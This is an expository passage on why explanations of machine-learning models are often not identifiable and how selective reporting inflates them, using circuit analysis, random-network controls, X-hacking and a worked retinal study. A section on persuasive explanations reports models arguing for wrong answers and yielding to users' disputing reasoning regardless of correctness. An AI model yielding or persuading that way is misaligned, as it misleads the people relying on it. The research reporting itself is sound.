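A model with only one input shows the difficulty. Suppose the input is a vessel angle, and the score for a certain eye equals the average score, 0.6. Completeness forces the credit to be zero. But near that eye's angle the score might be rising steeply, falling steeply or staying flat, since scores for distant angles can always make up the average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity holds generally for models flexible enough to bend in a few places, including ordinary neural networks. Someone who must choose between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the credits alone cannot be sure of doing better than a coin flip.

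The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used the credits to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's outputs near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

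Running the model many times on altered inputs does work. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears. The test never gives a false alarm and detects a real response more than 90% of the time, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This is practical for a network that takes milliseconds per image. Unlike drawing an attribution map, the test requires the researcher to start with a specific question.

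### Circuits and algorithms inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal parts to work out the algorithm it runs. These parts provide far more evidence than inputs and outputs do, so one might expect fewer rival explanations to fit the same model.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in different ways, for example as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they then searched for every way to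 interpret its units as logic gates that matched the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that carried out each algorithm's steps. To check a match, they replaced those units' activity with their activity on a different input and tested whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

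Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. The counts are inflated because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number. But a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

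*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network if the translation from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps can be as complicated as needed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it.

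The proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. Their language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The candidate algorithm picks the recipient from the order of the names. With a complicated translation, the match was 100% even in models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the match evidently came from the translation.

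Two further results make this less discouraging. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training it rose roughly in step with the model's performance. They also tested a learned translation that had fitted its training sentences perfectly. It matched poorly on sentences with new names, which exposed the explanation as false.

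### When the evidence singles out one explanation

Identifiability means that only one admissible explanation fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines this precisely for neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, some appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

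According to the paper, an interpretability task has three parts: a distribution of queries about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. A query can be about what the network does with ordinary inputs or about what it would do if someone changed an input or an internal unit. Each explanation *e* gives an answer to each query, and its risk is its average error:

L(e) = average over queries q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

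where D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researchers declared irrelevant beforehand.

In the angle example, the network is the artery model, the admissible explanations are "artery", "vein" and "average", and D is the squared difference in score. If the queries are ordinary photographs, the risks are 0, 0.02 and 0.005. "Artery" has the lowest risk, but scores vary between eyes with a variance of 1, and a small error in measuring the angles would hide the difference. If we add a query that narrows the arteries by two standard deviations and leaves the veins unchanged, the network's score rises by 2. The explanations predict rises of 2, 0 and 1, so the squared errors are 0, 4 and 1.

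The paper gives two reasons why a task may not be identifiable. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. This mainly affects methods that observe a network without intervening in it, and the paper's remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The remedy for this is to ask more questions, mainly through targeted interventions.

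A minimal case of overdetermination is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does one containing only B or one containing both. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. This leaves the circuit with both units, which a researcher would have excluded by insisting on the smallest circuit that fits the original outputs.

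Of the two remedies, only adding queries rules out explanations by testing them. The paper shows that, when some explanation fits perfectly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect fits. Admitting fewer explanations also shrinks the set, but it excludes candidates by assumption. For example, if "vein" is never on the list, "artery" is chosen over it without a test.

### The randomised-network control

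Running the salmon test on a neural network is easy, because researchers can make a version that has learned nothing. Leavitt and Morcos had already cited such a comparison for saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a general statistical test:

1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits. For a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from the network's internal activity, the score could be its accuracy.
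2. Run the whole method on the trained network and record the score.
3. Give the same architecture random weights and run the whole method again, including any search for the best explanation.
4. Repeat step 3 for B random networks.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

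The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, because much about a word's part of speech can be predicted from the word itself, and random layers preserve enough of the word to allow this. When a layer fails the test, the method has not shown that training contributed anything.

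A method that passes this test has picked up something that depends on training, but the researchers may still have named it wrongly. If a network has learned the artery angle, a probe for the vein angle will do almost as well as one for the artery angle, and both will pass if random networks represent both angles poorly. If the score is how well a circuit computes XOR, all 85 of Méloux and colleagues' circuits should pass too, since few random networks compute XOR at all. A retinal network that had learned to detect mascara would also pass, as would a probe for information that the network contains but never uses.

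Other controls rule out different alternative explanations. A researcher can randomise only one part of the network, or shuffle the labels, which keeps the photographs but breaks their link with the outcome. Testing a partly trained network can show when in training the finding appears. None of these controls separates two features that are correlated in the data.

### Choosing among the survivors

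A common reply is that every science has rival theories that fit the same data, and that scientists choose between them by criteria such as simplicity and how much each theory explains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this. Preferring theories on these grounds can rule out some explanations or make some more probable from the start.

A preference for simplicity often doesn't single out one explanation. In the network with units A and B, no preference that treats the two units alike can favor either one. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting the sparsest circuits didn't leave a single explanation either. The result also depends on what counts as simple. If it means using the fewest inputs, the artery and vein models are equally simple, and both are simpler than the average model. If it means having the smallest sum of squared weights, which a common training penalty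 favors, the average model is simplest, with a sum of 0.5 against 1 for each of the others. Sutter and colleagues could avoid trivial matches by allowing only linear translations, but they say that they cannot formally justify the restriction. Simplicity seems more useful for deciding which explanation to test first than for deciding which to accept.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply that having several explanations does no harm if each lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control may be enough for a clinic whose patients resemble the training data, but a biologist would study different vessels depending on which explanation she believed.

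Another option is to report every surviving explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends whenever the evidence cannot single one out. Nobody could use a list of 45,543 circuit readings, but researchers can state what the explanations have in common. For example, "the score rises when both angles narrow together" holds for the artery, vein and average models. This claim is weaker than "the network uses the arteries", but the data support it.

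Thackshanaramana measures agreement in individual cases by the average rank correlation between the explanations from several accurate models. When four models had an average above 0.7, a held-out fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When the average was below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time. A low average can indicate that an explanation depends on the choice of model. The measure cannot detect an error that all the models share, and models trained on the same photographs may all have learned the same camera quirk.

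### Drawing up the list of rivals

Which explanations survive testing depends on which candidates are tested, and researchers who favour one explanation can easily compare it only with weak rivals. Some rivals are features that correlate with the named one in the data, including traces of the camera and the clinic. Others are different readings of the same image, since a morph that narrows an angle may also darken the optic disc. Researchers may find more by retraining the network with different random starting weights or a different architecture and then repeating the search. The list of candidates should also include combinations of features, because a network can use two features in several ways.

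The next step is to write down what each rival explanation predicts for particular cases. Suppose that, in ordinary eyes, a certain colour around the disc also correlates with the two angles. Then all six explanations below fit the ordinary photographs about equally well. In the three test cases, the colour around the disc is average, and "narrow" means two standard deviations narrower than average.

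| What the score follows | Narrow arteries, average veins | Average arteries, narrow veins | Both narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artery angle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vein angle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whichever angle is narrower | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whichever angle is wider | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Colour around the disc | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two rows are the same, the test cannot separate those rivals, and the researchers need another case or have to treat the two as one claim. Without the last column, "whichever angle is wider" and "colour around the disc" would be indistinguishable. The predictions must also differ by more than the error in measuring the angles, and someone must be able to find or make the cases. The list of rivals may still be incomplete. If the scores are 1.4, 0.6 and 2.0, all six rivals are wrong, and a network that weights the arteries more heavily than the veins becomes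 the next candidate.

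## How choosing the most persuasive explanation misleads

A paper usually presents only one of several explanations that fitted a model. If the researchers chose it for fitting their data best or making the best story, it will look better supported than it is, because the usual statistics don't account for that choice.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this happens even when a researcher runs only one test. They think few researchers try many tests and report the best one. More often, a researcher looks at the data and then chooses a reasonable analysis, but different data would have led them to choose a different, equally reasonable one.

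In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about health care, and Republicans on one about the military. She can explain the pattern if it appears only in men, by saying that men are more ideological, or only in women, by saying that women are more sensitive to context. She tests whichever sex shows the pattern, so if there is no real pattern, she has two chances to find one, and her risk of a false positive is about 10% (1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>) instead of 5%.

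Gelman and Loken found such choices in published work. One study reported that, among men of high socioeconomic status, those with thicker arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the result became significant only after the researchers dropped two questionnaire items that they considered unreliable. Dropping them may have been sensible, but the decision depended on the data.

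Choosing the most persuasive explanation can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worried that a focus on misconduct would lead honest researchers with poor methods to think their work was fine.

An explanation of a model passes at least seven forks. For the network that predicts sex from a retinal photograph, they might be:

- The training seed: a network retrained from other random weights may rely more on the veins than on the arteries.
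- The explanation method: an attention map and a morph may draw attention to different parts of the eye.
- The layer: a probe may find the vessel angle in the middle of the network but not near the end.
- The example images: Dieck and colleagues noticed the vessels in photographs that their network had classified correctly, and its mistakes might have suggested something else.
- The name: if a morph narrows an angle and darkens the optic disc, one person will write "narrow angle" and another "dark disc".
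- The subgroup: if the pattern appears only in people over 60, a researcher can say that vessels change with age.
- The outcome: if the angle doesn't predict heart attacks, it may predict strokes, which would also count as a vascular finding.

Even with only two options each, seven choices give 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 ways to get from the same data to a finished explanation. The researcher uses one and may never notice the others.

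### What picking the best of fourteen does

Suppose a team tests fourteen features, none of which is related to the outcome, and the tests are independent. At the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one feature comes out significant is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. If the features overlap, the chance is lower, but it stays above 5% unless all the tests are effectively the same test.

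The winning feature will also look stronger than it is. Suppose the team compares 50 high-risk cases with 50 low-risk ones on fourteen features, none of which has a real effect. The difference between the groups on each feature still varies by chance, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The largest of fourteen independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.70 standard errors above the mean, so the best-looking feature should show a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations on average. If the team would have accepted a difference in either direction, the average is about 0.40.

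A difference of 0.34 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. If the model's AUC is 0.80, the worthless feature's explained share appears to be almost a third. In new cases, its expected share is zero. Larger samples reduce the exaggeration but not the 51% chance of a false positive. With 5,000 cases per group, the exaggeration falls to about 0.034 standard deviations.

### Looking for a model with the right explanation

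Software can deliberately search through accurate models until one supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this *X-Hacking*, which is also the title of their paper. To see how much opportunity there is for it, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each of 23 public data sets and noted the feature with the largest average SHAP value. They then had an automated package train other models for an hour. In about a third of the data sets, every model more accurate than the forest kept this feature in its top three. In about another third, almost all of the more accurate models dropped it from their top three.

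In data sets where nearly every model that beat the forest ranked a feature lower, the forest was the outlier, and someone who reports another model hides little. Choosing which model to report matters most in the remaining data sets, where accurate models disagree. Even when a feature's rank is stable, the direction of its effect can vary between models. In data on heart disease, the leading features were hard to move down the ranking, but several models that beat the forest reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

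Sharma and colleagues also tried software that searched for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for the targeted feature. It was about three times as fast as a random search for most features. Neither kind of search found an acceptable model for 20 of the 92 features they targeted.

Credit is hard to shift away from a feature when no other feature carries the same information. In simulated data, credit moved freely between two features that duplicated each other, and less freely as the overlap shrank. If all the inputs are independent, nobody can shift the credit without losing accuracy. Credit would therefore be easy to shift between two vessel angles with a correlation of 0.99.

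Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in published research. They propose that a reviewer who has the data could train many reasonable models, calculate the same explanation for each, and plot a histogram to see where the published one falls. A value far out in the tail is a reason to ask how the researchers chose their model, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because the reviewer's models may not be typical of the field. A reviewer can also check whether the code matches the procedure the paper describes.

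The choice of modelling software affects how freely someone can pick a persuasive explanation. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, ran two automated modelling packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. For each package, they took the models in the Rashomon set and found the feature that was among the most important in the largest share of them. They subtracted that share from 1 to get a "hackability" score. A score of 0.6 means that no feature is among the most important in more than 40% of the models. At small tolerances, AutoGluon scored close to zero on most data sets, while H2O's scores were markedly higher and more variable.

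Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The team limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors, and calculated feature importance differently for its neural networks than for its other models. A score of zero is also less reassuring than Woźnica and colleagues suggest, since models with the same leading feature can differ in the importance they give to all the others. Still, an analyst who accepts the single "best" model from either package will not learn whether models that perform almost as well have different explanations.

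### How well an arbitrary story would have done

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if almost any explanation would pass. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) showed this for gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity is supposed to reflect some biological process. Hundreds of studies had argued that a process matters in human cancer because its signature predicted patients' outcomes. Venet and colleagues applied the same argument to signatures unrelated to cancer, including one from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal and another from the brains of mice that had experienced social defeat. Both were significantly associated with survival in 295 patients with breast cancer.

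One study compared 47 published gene signatures for predicting breast cancer survival, each with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. About 60% of the published signatures failed to beat the best 5% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

The main reason was cell division, which is a well-known sign of a poor prognosis and is associated with the activity of much of the genome. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes whose activity rises and falls with a standard marker of it in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of the measured genes were correlated with this index, so a large random set will almost always contain some of them. Once they adjusted for the index, the association between the signatures and survival almost disappeared.

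The associations were real, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them. In another batch of random sets, 30% had p-values below 0.00001. The studies had tested whether their signatures had any association, when they should have compared them with arbitrary signatures.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction, although a biological signature predicts only one, and that they tried the unrelated signatures on only one cohort, where a signature can succeed by luck and then fail elsewhere. Fixing the direction would halve the number of random successes. The objection about luck is weaker, because cell division matters in other cohorts too. When Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second cohort, about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random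 sets, down from 40% in the first.

With enough candidates, some can also pass tests in several cohorts by chance. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than five million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 were significant in each of three cohorts, but none was significant in a fourth after correction for multiple tests.

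Researchers can make the same comparison for a retinal explanation. If men's eyes are larger on average, many distances in the photograph will differ between the sexes, including whichever one somebody names. Researchers could test the explanation more fairly by measuring 100 arbitrary distances and checking whether the named one separates the sexes better than at least 95 of them.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

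Researchers may also keep the explanation that convinces them most. This would do little harm if convincing explanations were usually true.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions with two possible answers and had them discuss five with a language model. Without feedback, an assistant that had argued only for wrong answers persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had argued only for right answers persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% for the assistant that had argued for wrong answers and 67% for the one that had argued for right answers. Arguments for the right answer had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

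The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a pilot got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so the false arguments may have seemed more intuitive. But readers of an explanation of a superhuman predictor are in much the same position as the people without feedback, since they cannot check the photograph to see which explanation is correct.

AI models that check answers have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and explain its answers, including the wrong ones. Fourteen models, including the one that wrote the answers, then judged each answer against the picture, with and without an explanation. The table gives the average rejection rates.

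| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in how well they told them apart. The judges accepted right answers 1.33 times as often as wrong ones when they saw no explanation and 1.24 times as often when they saw a plain justification, so with the justification, their acceptance was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right.

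Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, but the rhetoric did not make the explanations more persuasive. Generic text that did not mention the picture made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. Specific detail that fitted the answer seems to have swayed them, and any good explanation of a model contains a lot of such detail. But two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations.

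Persuasiveness is somewhat related to truth. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how language models respond when a user disputes their answer. The models gave way more often when the user supplied more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They gave way less often when their first answer had been right, but someone explaining a superhuman predictor rarely has a right answer to start from.

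### Automated hypothesis generation

Automated methods produce far more candidate explanations than people do, but they also let researchers count them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the texts down into about 1,000 features. A regression selects the 20 that together best predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts that activate each of the 20 and names the feature, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". Running this on speeches from the US Congress took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

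If none of the 1,000 features mattered, testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives. Movva and colleagues avoid this by screening the features on one part of the data and testing the 20 named hypotheses on held-out texts. The screening doesn't use those texts, so they have to correct for only 20 tests. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Across three data sets, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, compared with at most 24 for the rival methods.

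A feature can predict the outcome well and still get a name that doesn't. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a feature and texts that lack it. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the S of the name differs from the S of the feature by at most

δ = (1 − the lower of recall and precision) / (the lower of the share of texts that do not fit the name and the share that do not activate the feature)

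Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit its name, and precision is the share of texts fitting the name that also activate the feature. Suppose a feature has an S of 0.16, 5% of texts activate it, and 5% fit its name. If recall and precision are both 0.95, δ is about 0.05, so the name keeps an S of at least about 0.11. If they are both 0.80, δ is 0.21, and the name might predict nothing.

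Testing on held-out texts exposes chance findings but not a confounder that runs through the whole data set. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, report that earlier methods found the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to predict a Republican speaker. The phrase is associated with which party holds the majority, and the effect reverses in other sessions of Congress. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a way to select features after accounting for variables the researcher names, which helps with confounders that somebody has thought of.

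In ExperiGen, Sengupta and colleagues' system, one language-model agent proposes hypotheses, another tests them, and the first refines them using the results. For each starting hypothesis, the system divides the significance threshold by the number of refinement steps, but it doesn't adjust for the number of starting hypotheses. If each start carries a 5% risk of a false discovery, fourteen independent starts carry a 51% risk of at least one. Data scientists who reviewed the findings by hand put the share of false discoveries below 5%, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. That is encouraging, though plausible findings may sway human reviewers too.

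Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) tests about 10,000 features at once and names only those that pass. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.000005. Carlson instead limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses *k*. With *k* = 5 and a 5% limit, weaker effects can pass, but readers have to accept that up to four of the discoveries may well be false, without knowing which. Researchers have few other choices to make, and they can settle those in advance.

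### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to log every explanation the researchers considered, including those they dropped after a glance at a few images, so that they can correct for the number of tests. But Gelman (2016), commenting on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, argued that knowing how many analyses researchers ran is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on different data. A log can't include those, and researchers can rule them out only by committing to an analysis before seeing the data.

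Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the mean of a feature differs by half a standard deviation between two groups of 50 cases. A single test at the 5% level detects the difference about 70% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for fourteen tests, the threshold falls to 0.0036 and the chance of detection to about 34%. Getting back to 70% would take about 95 cases per group. Testing fewer explanations would reduce the number of cases needed.

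Null explanations come from running the same procedure on a randomised network, or on arbitrary features like the random gene sets. Software can produce them with little computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds take no more computation than running the network once, and methods that explain a finished model need no retraining. Null explanations take much more effort when people have to name the patterns. Ludwig and Mullainathan had 54 participants study one set of morphed faces, so 20 null sets with new participants would take another 1,080 people. Even one null set would be informative, though, if people named a pattern in it as readily as in the real set.

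Reporting all defensible analyses takes the most computing. Three options at each of the seven forks make 2,187 analyses, although many can share a trained network. Researchers must also decide which analyses are defensible, and they can bias the result by leaving some out. An explanation that holds up in nearly all the analyses may still be wrong, because they all use the same patients and cameras. An explanation that appears in only a few depends on choices that readers need to know about.

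## Fixing the hypothesis and the test before looking

Prespecification means fixing the hypothesis, the measurement and the test before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot choose an analysis based on its results. With a superhuman predictor, researchers cannot fix all three at the start, because the hypotheses come from looking at what the network has learned. They therefore have to commit in stages, each with data not used in earlier stages.

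### Four stages and four sets of data

| Stage | Data | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model | The largest set, split again for training, tuning and testing | The outcome label, the exclusions, and which people go into which set |
| Form hypotheses | Images from the model's own test set | The explanation tools, how to pick the images to inspect, and who will inspect them |
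| Screen | A small new set | Every hypothesis with its direction, how to measure each feature, and the threshold for going on |
| Confirm | A larger new set | The surviving claims with their minimum sizes, the test, the correction for several tests, and the result that would refute each claim |

Researchers have to split the data by person, not by image. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so if the left eye helped to suggest a hypothesis, the right eye isn't new evidence. The confirmation set is a lockbox that nobody opens until the model and the analysis are frozen. Ludwig and Mullainathan kept 19,009 cases untouched in this way, and the electrocardiogram study also had a lockbox.

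How large should the confirmation set be? To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 2(a + b)² / d²

people, where *a* depends on the significance level (1.64 for a one-sided test at 5%) and *b* on the chance of detecting the difference (0.84 for 80%). A difference of 0.25 needs 198 people per group. If nine claims reach this stage and the researchers apply a Bonferroni correction, *a* rises to 2.54 and the number to 366. The *d* in the formula should be the smallest difference that would still support the claim. The difference found in screening is usually too large.

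The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. It then accepts the last one that falls below its limit, along with all the smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The method suits a list of features better than a single crucial claim.

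### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went through all four stages to explain how a network predicts sex from retinal photographs. They trained the network on photographs from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on new hospital photographs, while Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with about 540 times as many training images.

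The team then made saliency maps and had the network alter photographs to look more "male" or more "female". In the male versions, thick tubes resembling extra vessels appeared and the optic disc stood out more. From this they took two themes, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and derived 14 hypotheses, each about a measurable feature and the direction in which it should differ between men and women.

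They screened all 14 on 100 photographs without correcting for the number of tests, then retested nine on 400 others with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, of which five passed. The table gives the differences between men and women in standard deviations, with a minus sign where the difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

| Prediction for men | Screening (100 images) | Confirmation (400 images) | Adjusted p |
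|---|---|---|---|
| More branch points | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel area, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Larger disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| More vessel area, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.404 |
| More vessel area, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
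| Smaller vessel-free central zone | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.416 |

The average difference fell from 0.69 to 0.14, and most of that drop was to be expected. With 50 images per sex, a feature passes a one-sided test at 5% only if the observed difference is at least 0.33, so a feature with a true difference of 0.25 passes only when chance inflates the observed value. Anyone who had planned the confirmation set around the difference of 1.07 for vessel branches would have thought 11 people per group was enough, but with that many people the chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 is about 15%.

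Luck may not fully explain the drop for the branches. It is about three standard errors, while picking the largest of fourteen would produce a drop of 1.7 on average. Some other difference between the two sets may have contributed. The women in the screening set were on average three years older than the men, while in the confirmation set the ages nearly matched.

Delavari and colleagues deliberately kept the screening set small so that only the largest effects would pass, but this made real effects easy to miss. A true difference of 0.25 would pass the screen about 35% of the time, and both stages at most 28% of the time. Testing all 14 hypotheses once, on all 500 images, with a Bonferroni correction would have detected it about 54% of the time. Screening makes more sense with hundreds of candidates or features that take a long time to measure, and even then a looser threshold would miss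 fewer real effects.

### Checking the five findings

The published p-values match one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are legitimate if the researchers fixed the directions beforehand. Two-sided tests double the p-values, and only three findings then remain significant after correction: the branch points, the branches and the dark ring.

Ten features, not nine, had p-values below 0.05 in screening, but the team never retested the tenth, the vessel area around the macula. If they had, and it had failed, correcting for ten tests would have raised the p-values for vessel length to 0.0501 and for the upper outer quarter to 0.054, leaving the same three features significant.

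The third problem is that the tests treat every image as independent. According to the team's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the 400 images came from 297 patients, so about a hundred people probably contributed images of both eyes. If the features of a person's two eyes are correlated at 0.5, the test statistics shrink by about 11%. Those three again remain significant, but none would if the tests were also two-sided.

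Branches and branch points are both counted from the same map of the vessels, so the three findings are closer to two independent ones. The dark ring has some outside support from a Japanese group, which reports in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* that it had earlier found higher green and blue intensities in women's retinal photographs. Delavari and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that mild abnormalities around the disc darken the ring. When they excluded the affected images, the difference fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the p-value rose to 0.053, as would be expected if the effect is real but the sample is smaller.

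The confirmation images, the screening images and part of the training set all came from the same hospital, so a quirk of its cameras could affect all three. The patient counts also imply that five people were in both the screening and confirmation sets. But the hospital patients in the training set averaged about 82 years old and those in the confirmation set about 43, so the findings did carry over to much younger people.

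The points above apply to claims of association. The preprint argues that because the hypotheses came from the network alone, the network must use these features. That doesn't follow, because the team did not report whether the network's score rises with features such as the number of branches.

### Teaching the features to people

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each participant saw 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the man's. They then watched a short presentation on the features, practised on 50 pairs with feedback, and judged 100 pairs again without feedback. The training took about 15 minutes. Both groups improved from 52% correct to 66%.

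Accuracy in a task like this is directly comparable with AUC, because both measure the chance of ordering a random pair correctly. The ophthalmologists' 65.9% therefore gives an explained share of 70% (0.159 / 0.228) against the study's own network and 34% (0.159 / 0.47) against the network of Poplin and colleagues. The first share is high partly because the study's own network was weak. Both shares are rough, because the photographs differed between the three tests.

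However, the gain may not come from the explanation, because no group practised with feedback without also seeing the presentation. Feedback alone improved the guesses of Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants, although they saw morphed faces, which show a pattern more clearly than real photographs do.

If the five confirmed features were independent and followed bell curves, someone who measured them perfectly and combined them as well as possible would get about 65% of the pairs right. But the features overlap heavily, and with only the branch points and the ring the figure is about 61%. The participants did better than that, which is another reason for doubt, because they may have learned something else from the practice pairs. Alternatively, people may see these features more accurately than the software measures them. Adding a group that received only the feedback, and another that received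 a presentation about features that had failed confirmation, would help separate these possibilities.

### Registering the plan

Preregistering a study means depositing a dated plan of its hypotheses, methods and analyses, so that others can compare the plan with the final report. The retinal study shows why the date is useful. Its preprint names three general themes, and only the journal version lists 14 hypotheses with directions. For the vessel-free zone, the preprint's text describes a larger radius in men, its table shows a larger radius in women, and the journal version gives "greater in females" as the hypothesis. The inconsistency is probably a writing slip, but the one-sided tests depend on directions chosen in advance, and readers can't check when the team chose them.

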